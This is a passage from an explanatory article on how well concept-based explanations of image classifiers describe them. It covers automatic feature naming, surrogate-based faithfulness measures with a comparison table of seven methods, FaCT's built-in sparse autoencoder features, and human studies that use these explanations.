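Image-text models can name thousands of features with little human effort, but the names vary in quality. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to name six features involved in a confusion between basketball and volleyball. Two of the names, "balls" and "jerseys", seem right. But CLIP-Dissect named a feature that responds to players' limbs "flexible", and one for a man in a sports shirt "rugby". These names were the best of the top three suggestions for each feature, so a fully automatic list would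 probably be worse.

Suppose the ten pictures that activate a feature most strongly all show basketball jerseys, but the feature also responds, more weakly, to race numbers and the numbers on buses. The label "jersey" fits all ten pictures but describes the feature badly, because it leaves out the other numbers. Showing where the feature is active helps with part of this problem. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes versions of the usual procedure that hide the inactive patches or mark the active ones, so that the naming model can distinguish a number from the shirt around it. Both versions still leave weaker examples, such as the buses, out of the top ten.

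A stricter check uses the name to predict the feature's behaviour on other pictures. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted such a check from work on language models. They divide pictures into patches and caption each patch. A language model reads the captions and activations for five of the ten pictures that activate a feature most strongly, and proposes a name. A language model then gets only the name and the captions for the other five pictures and five random ones, and predicts how active the feature is in each patch. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

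This check reveals when a name fits only the five pictures used to choose it. It would still miss the buses, because the strongly activating and random pictures leave out most of those that activate the feature moderately. An engineer can add some of these with little extra work.

Chiaburu and colleagues found that the scores didn't correlate with the standard measures of an autoencoder's quality, such as how well it rebuilds the activations or how few features it uses at once. Those measures didn't correlate with one another either. An accurate, sparse autoencoder can therefore have features that nobody can name correctly. Conversely, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features in language models can have plausible explanations even if they don't recur in another training run.

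A name based on a feature's top pictures can therefore suggest a test, but the fact that a feature named "jersey" affects the output does not show that the classifier uses jerseys.

### Rebuilding the output from the list

A complete list of concepts should be enough to work out the classifier's output. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tested seven methods this way in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They use a surrogate, a simple model that receives only the explanation and is meant to reproduce the classifier's output, and they measure faithfulness by how close the two outputs are.

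Earlier evaluations also used surrogates, but these relied too much on computation outside the explanation. The evaluation of ICE, a method that also factorises activations into non-negative parts, rebuilds the activations from the concepts and feeds them to the rest of the classifier. It never uses the importance scores, so they could all be wrong without affecting the result. The evaluation of ConceptSHAP, which searches for concepts that preserve the classifier's accuracy, trains an additional network with about a million parameters to turn the concepts back into activations. A person reading the explanation doesn't have this network. Both evaluations also checked only one class per picture and ignored errors in the other classes.

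Kumar and Ahuja replace all this with a sum. If $P(h; V_i)_k$ is the amount of concept $k$ in a picture with activations $h$, measured with the concept vectors $V_i$ for class $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance for the class, the rebuilt score is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\,P(h; V_i)_k .$$

They turn the rebuilt scores into probabilities $\hat p_i$ and compare them with the classifier's $p_i$:

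$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i| ,$$

averaged over the test pictures. If the classifier gives "basketball" 0.9 and "volleyball" 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the error is 0.2, which is the share of the probability that is in the wrong place.

The researchers tested the new measure on a perfect explanation, made from the classifier's own final weights, and on useless ones made from random numbers. The measure gave the perfect explanation an error of zero, and the error rose sharply when they randomised the importance scores. ICE's evaluation still gave a perfect result with random importance scores. One version of ConceptSHAP's evaluation matched the classifier's top class for 9% of pictures with the perfect explanation and 98% with random concepts. Random concepts also worked well in post-hoc concept bottleneck models.

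They then applied the seven methods to a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into about 100 kinds of object, and most of them to a network that predicts the face attributes in CelebA. Each method could use five concepts per output:

| | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the classifier (%) | Face attributes correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2 | 81.9 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7 | – |
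| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4 | 96.6 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9 | 76.1 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6 | 19.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3 | 51.0 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2 | 50.7 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 1.3 | – |

MCD and HU-MCD let a concept cover several directions instead of one, and CDISCO finds its concepts with a standard matrix decomposition. ACE wasn't among the seven.

Even the best method put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. In age estimation, the ages rebuilt from the autoencoder's features differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. MCD, HU-MCD and ICE also benefited from a remainder that covers what their concepts miss but that the explanation can't show to a reader. Adding concepts improved the two versions of MCD until they levelled off, but it made little difference or made things worse for four of the methods.

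CRAFT's error is almost the same as that of random concepts, yet its surrogate picked the classifier's top class for 90.6% of pictures. One likely reason is that the surrogate uses Sobol indices as weights, though they are shares of variance. Suppose a score is 10 times the amount of "jersey" plus 5 times the amount of "ball", and a picture has one unit of each. The true score is 15. The Sobol indices are 0.8 and 0.2, so the surrogate's score is 1. The order of the two concepts is right, but scores this small make the probabilities of all the classes nearly equal. The sum also can't be negative, so if a positive score means that an attribute is present, the surrogate would predict every attribute for every face, which may explain the 19.6%.

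CRAFT was also designed to explain one class at a time. To rebuild the volleyball score of a basketball picture, the surrogate has to describe the picture with concepts found only in volleyball pictures, which Kumar and Ahuja give as a main reason for the large errors. The benchmark therefore shows that adding up the items in CRAFT's list doesn't give the classifier's probabilities, although people who see a chart of concepts and importances may read it that way. It doesn't show that CRAFT picks the wrong features for "basketball".

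The test covers only the last layer, where a sum can reproduce the classifier exactly. In earlier layers, the path from features to output is non-linear, so a short list of features would probably do worse.

### A classifier that runs on its own features

FaCT avoids the need for a surrogate by making the features part of the classifier. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder into a network and pass only the rebuilt activations on to the later layers. Anything the autoencoder misses can't influence the output. The network consists of B-cos layers, which multiply their input by weights that themselves depend on the input. Multiplying these weights together gives an exact sum for each picture:

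$$\text{score of class } c = \sum_k \text{contribution of feature } k \text{ to } c .$$

For one picture of a school bus, a feature for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score. Adding the autoencoder lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 percentage points.

The contributions add up to the full score, but a feature's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. For example, if two features both equal 1, a score of $(u_1+u_2)^2$ is 4. Written as $(u_1+u_2)u_1 + (u_1+u_2)u_2$, it splits into contributions of 2 and 2. Removing one feature lowers the score by 3, because the weight on the other feature also falls. Contributions are still a good guide to which features matter. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted features in order of contribution, the score fell faster than when they ordered them by Sobol indices or sensitivities.

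In the earlier layers, deleting a few features made accuracy collapse. These features were active in every picture, and the researchers think they represent the average activations. An accurate list of the most important features for "basketball" would have to include them near the top, although they have nothing to do with basketball.

The FaCT paper also reports a study in which 38 volunteers each rated 46 collections of pictures from 1 to 5 for how interpretable the shared concept was. They rated FaCT's features much higher than the units of the same kind of network without an autoencoder. For early-layer features that had scored poorly, marking the relevant part of each picture raised the rating by about half a point. The volunteers didn't have to say what the concept was or predict anything, so a high rating shows that people saw a pattern, but they may not all have seen the same one.

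FaCT comes closest to a complete list, but the list has 8,192 or 16,384 features and only describes a classifier built this way, so an engineer who wants to check an existing model would have to replace it. Shortening the list makes it incomplete again. For a picture of a bridegroom, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) lists five named features that together add 9.48 to the score, the largest being a bride in a white dress with a bouquet (4.07). A last line gives the sum of 2,643 other concepts, which adds 0.26. Those concepts could still have large effects that mostly cancel, for example if some add 5 and others subtract 4.74.

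Other methods shorten the list of candidate concepts before they look at the classifier. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) answers a global question by averaging each concept's importance over all the pictures of a class. But its candidates come from a language model, and it drops those that overlap too little with the object. Water would probably not be on the list for a ship, so ConEx has the same gap as the part-based rules that left out backgrounds. Its experiments mostly test explanations of single pictures, so they don't show whether the class averages are right.

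### From a feature to an experiment

Extracted features are most useful as suggestions, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise treats them as hypotheses for controlled experiments. Fel and colleagues provide some evidence that people can learn from such suggestions. They showed people explanations of a biased classifier of huskies and wolves and asked them to predict its output for new pictures. People were right 94% of the time with CRAFT, 71% with ACE and 62% with no explanation. When CRAFT showed only the concepts, without maps of where they occur, people were right 85% of the time, about the same as with the best saliency method (82%). For another classifier, which distinguished two kinds of fox and made mistakes that were harder to understand, people did worse with CRAFT (52%) than with no explanation (60%).

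The engineer with the basketball classifier can look at pictures that activate the jersey feature moderately as well as strongly, and correct its name if necessary. She can then replace the jerseys with plain shirts, with the usual control for the editing, and count how many predictions change. If none do, she has learned something about that feature, even if its name was right and its importance score was high.

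The same approach could help with the hand X-rays. A hospital tag in every picture of one class is compact and frequent, so its segments would probably form their own cluster, and anyone who saw that cluster would know what to test. A blurred background has no such segment, and ACE finds only concepts that consist of groups of pixels, so its clusters for a blurred class might look like ordinary bones on an ordinary background.
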